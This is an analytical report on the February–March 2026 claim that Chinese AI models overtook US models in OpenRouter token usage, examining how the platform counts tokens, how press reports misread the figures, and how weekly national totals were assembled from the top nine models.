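# How Chinese AI models overtook US models in OpenRouter token usage, February–March 2026

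## OpenRouter, tokens and the February 2026 claim

OpenRouter is a US company that gives software developers access to several hundred AI language models through a single interface. It publishes rankings of how much text each model processes, measured in tokens. In late February 2026, National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, used those figures to compare models by their developers' country. By its tally, Chinese models processed 4.12 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9–15 February and US models processed 2.94 trillion, the first time the Chinese total had been larger. Within days, other outlets reported that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI in worldwide use, a much broader claim that needs evidence from more than one platform.

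### Tokens, APIs, open weights and agents

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It is often a whole word and sometimes part of one, and punctuation is usually separate. The request "Please fix the bug in this file." has seven words and, on a typical tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. A less common word such as "tokenization" often becomes two tokens, "token" and "ization". Developers build their own tokenizers, so the same sentence can give different counts on different models. A token count measures the amount of text, whether that text is error messages or careful argument. "Text" would therefore be more accurate than "information" in the definition given by People's Daily's *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (2026), which called the token the smallest unit of information that large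 models process.

Token volume, which Chinese reports often call "call volume", is the number of tokens a model reads plus the number it writes. If the model answers the request above with "Done.", the exchange totals ten tokens. If the developer's program also attaches a source file of 6,000 tokens, the total is 6,010. Requests with far more input than output are normal on OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens of the platform's traffic, found that by late 2025 the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. Input therefore makes up more than nine-tenths of the volume.

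An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software use another. For example, a company's program can use an API to send each incoming customer email to a model for sorting, without anyone typing into a chatbot's website.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, so any company with suitable computers can run it and sell access. Anthropic's Claude models are proprietary, which means Anthropic keeps the weights and controls who may offer them. In this report, a Chinese model is one whose developer is based in China, wherever the model runs. If its weights are open, a request may well run on an American company's servers for a customer in Germany.

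An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to plan a task, use tools such as a file editor or web search, and check the result. Each call typically resends the instructions and the work so far. Ten calls of the average size given above would use 64,000 tokens, so one programmer with an agent can easily use more tokens than many people asking single questions.

### What OpenRouter does, and who uses it

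A developer's program sends OpenRouter some text and the name of a model. OpenRouter forwards the request to a company that runs that model, known as a provider, and passes the answer back. If the provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically tries another provider of the same model. The provider reports how many tokens it processed. OpenRouter uses that number to calculate the cost, deducts it from the customer's prepaid credits, and records the time, the model and the token count. By default, it does not keep the text.

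All the models accept the same format of request, so switching from an American model to a Chinese one can take as little as changing a name in the code. The rankings therefore change quickly, whether the cause is a real shift in developers' preferences, a promotion or a fad.

OpenRouter passes on the providers' token prices without a markup and earns a 5.5% fee, with a minimum of $0.80, when a customer buys credits. A $100 purchase therefore brings in $5.50 whichever models the customer uses. Customers can also connect their own provider accounts, in which case OpenRouter charges 5% of the usual price for usage above a monthly allowance. Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, estimated the company's revenue at $50 million a year in March 2026, up from $19 million at the end of 2025. If the 5.5% fee were its only income, that would mean roughly $900 million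 a year in credit purchases. Because the company's income depends on dollars spent while its rankings count tokens, a trillion tokens on a free model earn it no fee but still move that model up the chart.

Press accounts of the February claim often said that OpenRouter had more than 5 million developers, with 47.17% of users in the United States and 6.01% in China. National Business Daily gave these numbers, and The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US... What’s the Reason?* repeated them in South Korea, dating the percentages to "last year". The 5 million figure comes from Aubakirova and Midha (2025), *State of AI*, the post with which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched the 100-trillion-token study in December 2025. The percentages come from a table in the study's web edition, OpenRouter's *State of AI*, and are shares of tokens, not users,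 grouped by the billing country of the account that paid. The study's data end in November 2025.

Billing country is only a rough guide to where users are. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that some users pay through third parties or shared company accounts, and a firm with staff in Shenzhen and a billing entity in Singapore would count as Singaporean. Singapore ranks second in the table, with 9.21%, ahead of Germany with 7.51%. The data also don't justify two decimal places. A neighboring table gives North America 47.22%, but the United States and Canada add up to 49.07% in this one, so the two tables cannot use the same base.

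The correction matters because the Asia Business Daily used the numbers to argue that nearly half of OpenRouter's users are American and yet they choose Chinese models more often. That may be true, but the 47.17% figure doesn't show it. The figure covers traffic to all models before the February surge, so it doesn't show which country's customers sent the extra tokens to Chinese models in February. It does support the weaker claim that accounts billed in mainland China were a small part of the platform in 2025. The language figures are consistent with that claim, with 82.87% of tokens in English and 4.95% in simplified Chinese.

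### The claim as published and as repeated

GMT8 Press' *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026), a news flash of 26 February, included the figures for both weeks that National Business Daily had compared.

| Week in February 2026 | Chinese models (trillion tokens) | US models (trillion tokens) | Chinese total as a multiple of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 | 4.12 | 2.94 | 1.40 |
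| 16–22 | 5.16 | 2.70 | 1.91 |

At the average request size of late 2025, 4.12 trillion tokens is about 640 million requests. The Chinese total in the second week was 127% higher than three weeks before, so the earlier total was about 2.3 trillion. Four of the five most-used models in the second week were Chinese: MiniMax's M2.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V3.2.

These four developers and three others account for most of the Chinese models in OpenRouter's rankings in early 2026. The last column below shows the earlier volume Aubakirova and colleagues counted for each. Their count covers only open-weight models, so Anthropic is missing from the original list and OpenAI appears with only 1.65 trillion tokens. Alibaba also sells proprietary models, so its row understates how much its models were used.

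| Developer | What it is | Model family | Open-weight tokens on OpenRouter, Nov 2024–Nov 2025 (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou laboratory with a hedge fund as its parent | DeepSeek | 14.37 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing group | Qwen | 5.59 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai AI company | MiniMax M2, M2.5 | 1.26 |
| Z.ai | Beijing AI company, also known as Zhipu | GLM | 1.18 |
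| Moonshot AI | Beijing AI company | Kimi | 0.92 |
| Xiaomi | Beijing maker of phones, appliances and cars | MiMo | outside the top ten |
| StepFun | Shanghai AI company | Step | outside the top ten |

The five companies with token figures processed a total of 23.3 trillion tokens in about thirteen months. National Business Daily's total for Chinese models in the week of 16–22 February alone is more than a fifth of that. MiniMax's usage grew even faster. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported on 25 February that M2.5 alone had reached 2.45 trillion tokens in a week, nearly twice what all of MiniMax's open-weight models processed over the whole study period.

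Gülen made a slightly earlier version of the same claim, with a headline figure of 61% of "total token consumption" for Chinese models. Based on National Business Daily's totals, Chinese models had 58% of combined Chinese and US usage in the first week and 66% in the second. These shares are close to 61%, which suggests that Gülen's "total" also covered only the leading models and not everything on the platform.

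As the claim spread, some news reports described OpenRouter usage as global usage. TVB's *China's AI models surpass US on usage rankings for the first time* (2026), from Hong Kong, opened with "worldwide use" of Chinese models and named OpenRouter only further down. *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage*, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, named OpenRouter in its first sentence but still wrote of "global token usage". It credited National Business Daily for the national totals of 5.16 and 2.7 trillion tokens. It also gave per-model figures of about 1.7 trillion for M2.5, 997 billion for Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in second place and 798 billion for DeepSeek V3.2, but these covered a different week, so the national totals cannot be reconstructed from them.

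Other versions presented the figures as a measure of AI use in each country. GMT8 Press wrote in its headline that "China's AI usage" had passed that of the United States, and *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) made the same error in April. The figures counted tokens by the nationality of the model's developer. Mainland Chinese accounts had paid for about 6% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so the claim about each country's use was close to the reverse of the truth.

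The reported date also changed. TVB's wording implies that Chinese models overtook US models "for the very first time" in the week of 16–22 February, which is a week late. Yang gave the date as the first two weeks of March. By July, Global Times (2026) was referring to a "widely cited" figure that showed Chinese models passing US models in monthly volume, although the published comparison was weekly.

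Some outlets were more careful. Lin (林, 2026), writing for the state news agency Xinhua in late March, cited OpenRouter's data for the overtaking and limited the claim to weekly volume. Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026) also cited OpenRouter correctly, but inferred "a significant shift in the global AI landscape" from its numbers. OpenRouter is partly responsible for such broad readings, since its data page promotes the figures as an authoritative dataset and lists a US government institute, Reuters and the Brookings Institution among those who have used them.

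The Chinese models' lead lasted well beyond one week, but it was not continuous. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counted the week to 22 November as the thirtieth in a row with Chinese models ahead. That streak began only at the end of April, so US models must have regained first place at least once in the spring.

### The position through 2025

The 100-trillion-token study is the best account of the preceding period. Three of its five authors worked at OpenRouter and two at a16z, and they had access to non-public records of the model, provider, timing and token counts of billions of requests, but not the text. Most of its comparisons between models cover 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Its definition of a Chinese model covers any whose developer was in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, which is slightly broader than the usual press definition.

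Chinese open-weight models began that period with as little as 1.2% of a week's tokens and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with most of the growth in the second half of the year. They averaged about 13.0%, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from the rest of the world and 70% for proprietary models from outside China. The remaining 3% or so may be Chinese proprietary models or rounding.

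The study gives no separate figure for US models. Its non-Chinese groups together average about 84%, but they include European developers such as France's Mistral, so the American share must have been somewhat lower. In *AI调用量连续20周超美国，中国大模型靠什么抢市场？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (刘, 2026) similarly put US developers at about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens for the week of 22 September 2025, with Google alone at 39%, and Chinese developers at under 20%. The whole platform handled 4.92 trillion tokens that week, less than the total National Business Daily reported for Chinese models alone for 16–22 February 2026.

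Aubakirova and colleagues thought the split between open and proprietary models was stabilizing. Open-weight models from all countries had about a third of the tokens by late 2025, and they put the "equilibrium" at roughly 30%. The first week in which Chinese models led began ten weeks after the study's data ended.

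## What OpenRouter's token figures count

National Business Daily took its numbers from OpenRouter's public rankings, so its national totals follow OpenRouter's counting rules. OpenRouter now prints those rules below the rankings, in wording that dates from October 2026, eight months after Chinese models first took the lead. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* of 25 February had only one-line captions, but other records show that most of the rules already applied at that time.

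| Rule in October 2026 | Did it apply in February 2026? |
|---|---|
| Prompt tokens and completion tokens go into one sum | Yes |
| Days run from midnight to midnight UTC | Yes |
| Each variant of a model has its own rank | Yes |
| Requests that a user or app keeps private do not count | Unconfirmed |
| The Top Models chart names nine models and pools the rest as "Others" | Probably |
| The Market Share chart compares requests | No, it compared tokens |

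OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token study already added prompt and completion tokens together in December 2025, and it used UTC weeks. According to OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026), the company released a daily dataset in May 2026 that matches the public chart. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* documents that the dataset also adds prompts and completions, uses UTC days, and starts on 1 January 2025. Anyone with an OpenRouter key can therefore recount the February weeks, though the results may differ slightly from what the newspaper saw because OpenRouter sometimes restates figures.

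The February leaderboard shows that variants were ranked separately, since the free version of Trinity Large Preview, from the US company Arcee AI, held ninth place as its own entry. The number of models named individually is less certain. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an April analysis, used a top-nine chart, but OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) named the top ten in September.

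The effect of the privacy rule is the hardest to assess. If companies with confidential code hide their requests more often than hobbyists do, and also prefer Claude or GPT, the rankings understate the use of US models. Readers can't test this from the rankings because they omit the hidden requests.

### Weeks, months and variants

The week of 9–15 February, measured in UTC, ran from 8 a.m. Monday to 8 a.m. the next Monday in Beijing, and from 7 p.m. Sunday to 7 p.m. the next Sunday in New York. The eight-hour difference between UTC and Beijing time affects about 5% of the week, far too little to create a lead of 1.18 trillion tokens.

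The leaderboard's sliding window causes larger discrepancies. "This Week" on the leaderboard means the latest seven complete days, while the weekly setting in OpenRouter's data service uses weeks that start on Monday, as National Business Daily did. The leaderboard of 25 February showed MiniMax M2.5 with 2.09 trillion tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in second place. Gülen, writing the same day, reported 2.45 trillion tokens for M2.5 in a single week and Chinese models in all top three places. Both can be right if Gülen's week ended a few days earlier, which seems the most likely explanation.

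Monthly figures are easier to misread. In one monthly leaderboard from early 2026, also titled OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 2.53 trillion tokens. That is about 0.59 trillion a week, compared with M2.5's weekly total of 2.45 trillion.

The rankings list variants of the same model separately, which splits the model's use across several rows. In late October 2026, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth for the week with 12.6 trillion tokens, while the paid variant ranked outside the top ten with 1.47 trillion. Their combined 14.07 trillion would have ranked third, ahead of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash at 13.8 trillion. Variants below the cutoff are counted under Others, which also affects the national totals.

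### How the same task gives different counts

The rankings use each provider's own token count, so OpenRouter warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. The differences in token counts can be large. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville measured the effect of Anthropic's tokenizer change between two versions of Claude Opus.

OpenRouter records both the provider's token count and a uniform count for every request. The uniform count treats every four characters in the basic English set as one token, and each character outside that set, such as a Chinese character or an emoji, as one token. Summerville compared the two counts for customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Equivalent text came to 32–45% more Anthropic tokens with Opus 4.7, depending on the length of the prompt.

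Suppose a developer sends 48,000 characters of code, or 12,000 tokens on the uniform count. Using Summerville's median ratios for prompts of that size, the code comes to 13,680 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 18,240 on Opus 4.7. The same code therefore adds a third more tokens to Anthropic's volume on OpenRouter when sent to Opus 4.7. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison ran one text through both tokenizers and got a ratio of 1.46, above the 1.0 to 1.35 range Anthropic had announced.

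Opus 4.7 came out after February, so it didn't affect the original claim, but it shows how much token counts can differ. For tokenizers to explain the whole Chinese lead in the week of 9–15 February, the same text would have had to come to 40% more tokens on Chinese models than on US models. That is within the range Summerville found between two versions of one model, though it would have had to be the average across all the models involved. Tokenizers could conceivably explain that week's lead, but they could hardly explain the following week's, which would have required a difference of 91%.

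Answer length has a limited effect on token volume because most of the volume is input. On prompts below 2,000 tokens, the median answer from Opus 4.7 was 114 uniform tokens, 62% shorter than the 302 from Opus 4.6. If the tokenizer treats answers as it treats prompts, a 1,000-token prompt and its answer still produce 25% more volume on Opus 4.7 (about 1,620 tokens in and 185 out) than on Opus 4.6 (about 1,110 in and 335 out).

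Reasoning models also write intermediate steps before they answer, often out of the user's sight. OpenRouter's study counts these reasoning tokens as part of the completion. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that such models use hundreds of tokens on average on simple knowledge questions, and that proprietary models from leading laboratories use far fewer than open-weight ones. If a model writes 300 tokens of hidden reasoning before giving a 20-token answer to a 20-token question, the total is 340 tokens instead of 40.

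Since most of the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter have open weights, hidden reasoning probably inflates the Chinese total relative to the American one. The inflation is modest for typical requests. If Chinese models wrote 800 tokens per answer, twice the late-2025 average, a request would grow from 6,400 tokens to 6,800. Removing that excess from the Chinese total for 9–15 February leaves 3.88 trillion tokens, still well above the US total of 2.94 trillion. However, the effects of longer output and tokenizer differences multiply, so with doubled output, a tokenizer difference of 32% would close the gap in that first week. Wordy models may inflate the total more in agents, where one call's output can return as the next call's input.

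### Users, money and work

OpenRouter states that its rankings don't measure users or spending. A few heavy users can use more tokens than many light users combined. Coding requests routinely have more than 20,000 input tokens, so a programmer who sends 100 of them in a day, with answers of average length, uses about 2.04 million tokens, as many as 319 people who each send one average request.

Models can rank very differently by spending than by tokens. Liu (刘, 2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that in the week of 16–22 November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 65 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens but accounted for only 5.2% of spending on writing code, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 5.5.

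The count also doesn't measure how much useful work a model did. If an answer fails and the developer tries again, both attempts count. Repeated input counts too, even when the provider reads it from a cache (a store of text it has already processed) and charges much less for it. In Summerville's data, 93% of the extra tokens on prompts above 128,000 tokens were read from the cache.

### Tokens and requests

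A request is one call to a model, whatever its length. OpenRouter notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, measured adoption by request counts. OpenRouter's Market Share chart has also counted requests since at least September 2026.

In the week beginning 19 October, five Chinese developers had 45.7% of text requests: DeepSeek 26.5%, Z.ai 10.7%, Alibaba's Qwen 4.7%, MiniMax 2.0% and Tencent 1.8%. OpenAI had 18.5% and Anthropic 5.5%. A developer whose name is missing from the archived table had 20.1%.

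That developer is almost certainly Google. Two weeks later, another copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* showed Google with 13.6%, after a 5% fall in its weekly requests. If the unnamed row belonged to another developer, Google's October share would have been below ninth-placed Tencent's 1.8% and would have had to grow at least sevenfold in two weeks. Typesafe is less likely. Its Jev models received even more short requests than DeepSeek's in October, but the November table doesn't list it, although Jev's requests had grown. Including Google, the three large US developers had 44.1%.

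The gap was much wider when measured in tokens. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) is the source for the October week's figures, and *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席*, from the Chinese technology news site DoNews, is the source for the November week's.

| Week in 2026 | Chinese requests (%) | US requests (%) | Ratio | Chinese tokens (trillion) | US tokens (trillion) | Ratio |
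|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 October | 45.7 | 44.1 | 1.04 | 93.54 | 22.5 | 4.2 |
| 2–8 November | 47.2 | 38.7 | 1.22 | 116.18 | 13.98 | 8.3 |

Part of the difference arises because the request shares include all of a developer's text models, while the token totals include only those in the top nine. The next table compares each developer's October requests with the tokens of its models in the weekly top ten. The last column is a minimum because it omits the developer's smaller models.

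| Developer | Share of requests (%) | Tokens of its top-ten models (trillion) | Minimum share of platform tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.5 | 52.8 | 28.1 |
| Google | 20.1 | none in the top ten | unknown |
| OpenAI | 18.5 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Z.ai | 10.7 | 19.0 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 5.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| MiniMax | 2.0 | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| Tencent | 1.8 | 9.0 | 4.8 |

Google had a fifth of all requests but no model in the top ten by tokens, so none of its tokens counted toward the US total. Its small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, received 89 million requests that week in OpenRouter's 10K context band. If each had used a full 10,000 tokens, they would have totaled 0.89 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what the tenth-placed model processed.

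Request length explains much of the rest. DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent together had 41.0% of requests but at least 49.7% of tokens, so their average request was at least 21% longer than the platform's. MiniMax's average request was more than three times as long as the platform's. These shares are approximate because the leaderboard's seven days may not match the calendar week. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had 35.4 trillion tokens on the leaderboard and 33.6 trillion in Yicai Global's report.

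The two measures can move differently. In the November week, the US token total fell 32.4% from the week before, while OpenAI's requests rose 2%, Anthropic's rose 1% and Google's fell 5%. A US model dropping out of the top nine could cause such a fall without much change in use.

Developers whose models handle many small jobs, such as sorting emails, tend to have a larger share of requests than of tokens, while the reverse is true for those whose models read large amounts of code. In February, the Chinese lead in tokens was only 1.4 to 1 in the first week, so a count of requests for that month might have shown no lead at all. The Market Share chart compared tokens at that time, so it can't be used to check this.

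### Checking a quoted figure

Liu's 23 November article for Yicai is a useful test case because it switches between units, time windows and variants. Its headline refers to 调用量 ("call volume"), which sounds like a number of requests, but the totals are 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for US models, a ratio of 5.8. Two weeks earlier, the ratio in requests had been 1.2. The size of a number often indicates the unit. At the average request length of late 2025, 210 trillion tokens is about 33 billion requests, so a weekly figure in the trillions must be tokens.

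The article then cites the monthly leaderboard, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had 226 trillion tokens, more than seven times its total for the previous month. Liu adds that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro grew even faster, by over 999%. OpenRouter calculates these rates by comparing the latest thirty days with the thirty days before. The DeepSeek model dates from 17 October, so the earlier period included only about a week of its use. Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared in the rankings in the week of 19–25 October, so it had even less earlier use. Growth of several hundred percent often means that a model is new, so its launch date is worth checking before drawing conclusions from the rate.

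Liu also cites MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which rose by 461% in a week to 4.29 trillion tokens, as a sign that more new Chinese models are reaching developers. But its free and paid variants had together processed 14.07 trillion tokens in a week in late October. Whichever variant Liu's figure covers, the other processed fewer tokens, since the only Chinese models ranked higher were from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent. The combined total was therefore below 8.6 trillion, at least 39% lower than a month before. When a report doesn't specify which variant of a model it means, an apparent surge may just be customers moving from the free version to the paid one.

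## Adding up the Chinese and US totals week by week

OpenRouter ranks models and developers but doesn't publish totals by country, so National Business Daily and Yicai calculated their own. They assigned each model at the top of the weekly chart to a country, added up each country's tokens and compared the totals. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but it leaves out every model lower on the chart, and those models probably processed about half of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of the Chinese lead.

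### Which country a model belongs to

Both newspapers count tokens by the model's developer, the natural choice for seeing whose models people prefer. Counting by host, the company whose servers run the model, would suit other questions, such as who earns money from the computing, and would move many tokens to the US side. On Substack, leonliao wrote in *China AI System #4* that the growing use of Chinese models abroad probably runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The weekly chart doesn't show hosts, so nobody can use it to convert the published totals to a count by host.

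Counting tokens by developer also misses Chinese influence on US models built from Chinese weights. In March 2026 the US company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model. After users noticed how closely it resembled Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, Cursor acknowledged that it had started from Kimi's weights, according to *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026), published by Yicai. Composer 2 would count as American, but it probably had little effect on the OpenRouter totals because Cursor offers it in its own coding tool.

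Some analysts mix the two rules. Codesota counts TNG Tech, a German company that makes variants of DeepSeek's models, as Chinese, but Nvidia's Nemotron models as Western. The choice did not affect Codesota's Chinese total for the spring, because the six largest Chinese developers account for all of it.

Anonymous models matter more. Developers sometimes test a new model on OpenRouter under an invented name, and its developer and country are unknown until someone claims it. At least three such models from February and March 2026 turned out to be Chinese. The table also includes a later case from August.

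| Name on OpenRouter | First listed (2026) | Developer confirmed it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | 12 February | Z.ai's GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | 18 March | An early build of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Healer Alpha | March | By 20 March | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | 26 August | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash |

*Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026), a blog post that already suspected the model was GLM-5, gives its listing date. GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026) reports Z.ai's confirmation, which the coding-tool company Kilo, which offered the model to its users, repeated in *The Secret is Out*. The anonymous period ran into the first four days of the week of 9–15 February. If National Business Daily left Pony Alpha out, the true Chinese total for that week was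 higher than 4.12 trillion tokens by an unknown amount.

Hunter Alpha was used enough to affect a national total. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* reports that it passed one trillion tokens while still anonymous. Many developers guessed that it was DeepSeek's next model, but it came from Xiaomi, another Chinese company. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported Xiaomi's announcement, and Chen (2026), in *Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha*, identified the companion model. Xiaomi came forward three days after the week of 9–15 March ended, so anyone adding up that week's tokens at the start of the next week would have had to guess that Hunter Alpha was Chinese. The Chinese total for 16–22 March included Xiaomi's test version. Part of the 57% jump in the Chinese total between those two weeks may therefore come from counting Hunter Alpha as Chinese for the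 first time.

Analysts can sometimes identify who made an anonymous model before the developer confirms it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes how researchers traced Ox Alpha to Z.ai on 23 August, three days before the company's confirmation. They compared its technical settings with those of 422 models in OpenRouter's catalog, and only entries for GLM, Z.ai's model family, matched. They then compared how many tokens each candidate counted in the same texts. Related models usually share a tokenizer, so matching counts across many texts are good evidence of a common family. By then Ox Alpha had reached first place on OpenRouter, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*, so a weekly tally that ignored it would have missed the platform's most-used model.

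### Adding only the top nine

The published national totals count only the top nine models in OpenRouter's weekly chart and leave out the rest, which the chart groups as "Others." The clearest proof is in the crypto news site Coinlive's report on 13–19 April. Four Chinese models were in the top nine that week: DeepSeek V3.2 with 1.28 trillion tokens, MiMo-V2-Pro with 1.15 trillion, MiniMax M2.5 with 1.05 trillion and MiniMax M2.7 with 0.961 trillion. Their counts add up to 4.441 trillion, exactly the total given for Chinese models. That total includes nothing from Alibaba's Qwen or Z.ai's GLM, although Codesota shows that they processed 9.71 and 4.58 trillion tokens over the preceding weeks.

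The total of 5.16 trillion tokens for 16–22 February works the same way. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported seven-day volumes from about that time of 2.45 trillion for MiniMax M2.5, 1.21 trillion for Kimi K2.5 and 0.88 trillion for GLM-5. CGTN's figure for DeepSeek V3.2, from a few days later, was about 0.80 trillion. These add up to 5.3 trillion, slightly more than the published total for all Chinese models. The different seven-day windows can explain the excess, but the published total is too small to include a fifth model.

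Original reports usually mention the restriction in a short phrase. *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (GMT8 Press, 2026) gave the national totals for the week of 30 March to 5 April as those "among the listed AI large models". Yang repeated the numbers without that phrase, giving 27 trillion tokens worldwide, of which Chinese models processed 12.96 trillion and US models 3.03 trillion. Taken literally, this would mean models from other countries processed 11 trillion tokens, or 41% of the total. When the two national totals fall that far short of the platform total, they almost certainly cover only a few leading models.

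The same omission explains the 61% share that Gülen reported for Chinese models in February. According to Aigazine, that figure comes from dividing the Chinese models' 5.3 trillion tokens by the roughly 8.7 trillion processed by the top ten models. If the whole platform processed about 14 trillion tokens that week, the leading Chinese models had about 38% of them. Aigazine still concluded that most activity on OpenRouter went through Chinese models.

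A cutoff at ninth place favors the country whose token usage is concentrated in a few models. Suppose country A has five models with 1 trillion tokens each, and country B has two models with 1 trillion each and twelve with 0.5 trillion each. Country B leads by 8 trillion to 5 trillion. But the top nine are all five of A's models, B's two large ones and two of its smaller ones, so A leads by 5 trillion to 3 trillion when only the top nine are counted.

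Counting only the top nine models can understate China's share. According to 刘, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine in late November 2025. A top-nine sum for that week would have left out DeepSeek and Qwen, even though Chinese open-weight models had averaged 13% of OpenRouter's tokens over the preceding year. Some of the sudden rise in February may therefore reflect Chinese use becoming concentrated in a few models popular enough to make the top nine.

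A single model near the cutoff can change whether a country's use seems to rise or fall. For 16–22 March, Lv reported 3.536 trillion tokens for US models, up 7.3% from the week before. BestHub's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026) reported 2.954 trillion, down 10.3%. Both give 7.359 trillion for Chinese models. The likely explanation, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026), is that someone merged Xiaomi's test and official versions before taking the top nine models. That freed one place, which probably went to a US model with the 0.58 trillion tokens missing from BestHub's total.

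Larger swings are just as hard to interpret. Chu (2026) reported in the Global Times article *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that the Chinese total grew by 51%, or about 29 trillion tokens, in the week of 5–11 October, while the whole platform grew by only about 6 trillion. Developers may have switched to the leading Chinese models, or some Chinese models may have risen from the "Others" category into the top nine, but the totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

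### The weekly series

The table lists the published totals in date order, in trillions of tokens. "About" marks a figure calculated from the next week's growth rate. For example, Chinese models had 12.96 trillion tokens in the week of 30 March to 5 April, up 31.48% from the week before, so the earlier total was 12.96 ÷ 1.3148, or about 9.86 trillion. The last column shows which country was ahead, including in weeks where the totals are missing but later reports imply the answer.

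| Week in 2026 | Chinese models | US models | Platform total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 February | about 2.3 | missing | missing | US |
| 9–15 February | 4.12 | 2.94 | 13.95 (probable week) | China |
| 16–22 February | 5.16 | 2.70 | missing | China |
| 23 February–1 March | missing | missing | missing | US (implied) |
| 2–8 March | missing | missing | missing | China (implied) |
| 9–15 March | 4.69 | 3.29 | about 16.9 | China |
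| 16–22 March | 7.36 | 3.54 | 20.4 | China |
| 23–29 March | about 9.86 | about 3.01 | about 22.7 | China |
| 30 March–5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 | 27 | China |
| 6–12 April | about 5.83 | about 4.07 | 20.6 to 27 | China |
| 13–19 April | 4.44 | 4.91 | 20.6 | US |
| 20–26 April | missing | missing | missing | US (implied) |
| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | China |
| 30 November–6 December | 135.43 | 21.26 | 235 | China |

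Two of the February entries are less certain than the rest. The 2.3 trillion figure is derived from National Business Daily's three-week growth rate. It belongs to 2–8 February if those three weeks include 16–22 February, and to the week before if they don't. National Business Daily also put the platform total at 13.95 trillion in mid-February, most likely for 9–15 February. That figure must cover all models, since the top ten had only about 8.7 trillion around that time.

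The most recent row comes from *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), on China National Radio's website (央广网), and adds up ten models instead of nine. The four largest US developers led in requests that week, with 46.9% against 43.9% for the four largest Chinese developers. There were 8.16 billion requests in all, and the average request had grown to about 28,800 tokens.

### Whether the other models could reverse the result

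Although nobody published the countries of the models under Others, it is possible to calculate how far those models would have had to favor the US to cancel the Chinese lead. Let C and U be the Chinese and US top-nine sums, let O be the tokens under Others, and let s be the US share of Others. The simplifying assumption is that every model under Others is either American or Chinese. The two countries are then level when

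U + sO = C + (1 − s)O, which gives s = ½ + (C − U) ÷ 2O.

For 9–15 February, Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 4.12 trillion tokens and US models for 2.94 trillion, a Chinese lead of 1.18 trillion. Subtracting their combined 7.06 trillion from the week's total of 13.95 trillion leaves 6.89 trillion under Others. To draw level, US models would have needed 4.04 trillion of those tokens, a share of s = 0.5 + 1.18 ÷ (2 × 6.89), or about 59%.

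The result doesn't depend much on the exact platform total. If the 13.95 trillion figure belongs to a neighboring week, the break-even share would be 62% if the true total for 9–15 February was 12 trillion tokens, and 57% if it was 15 trillion.

The assumption of only two countries is false, since OpenRouter also has models from the French company Mistral and others. With those included, US models needed to account for 1.18 trillion more of the tokens under Others than Chinese models did, or 17% of Others. If third countries had a tenth of Others, for example, a US share just above 53% and a Chinese share just below 37% would have been enough.

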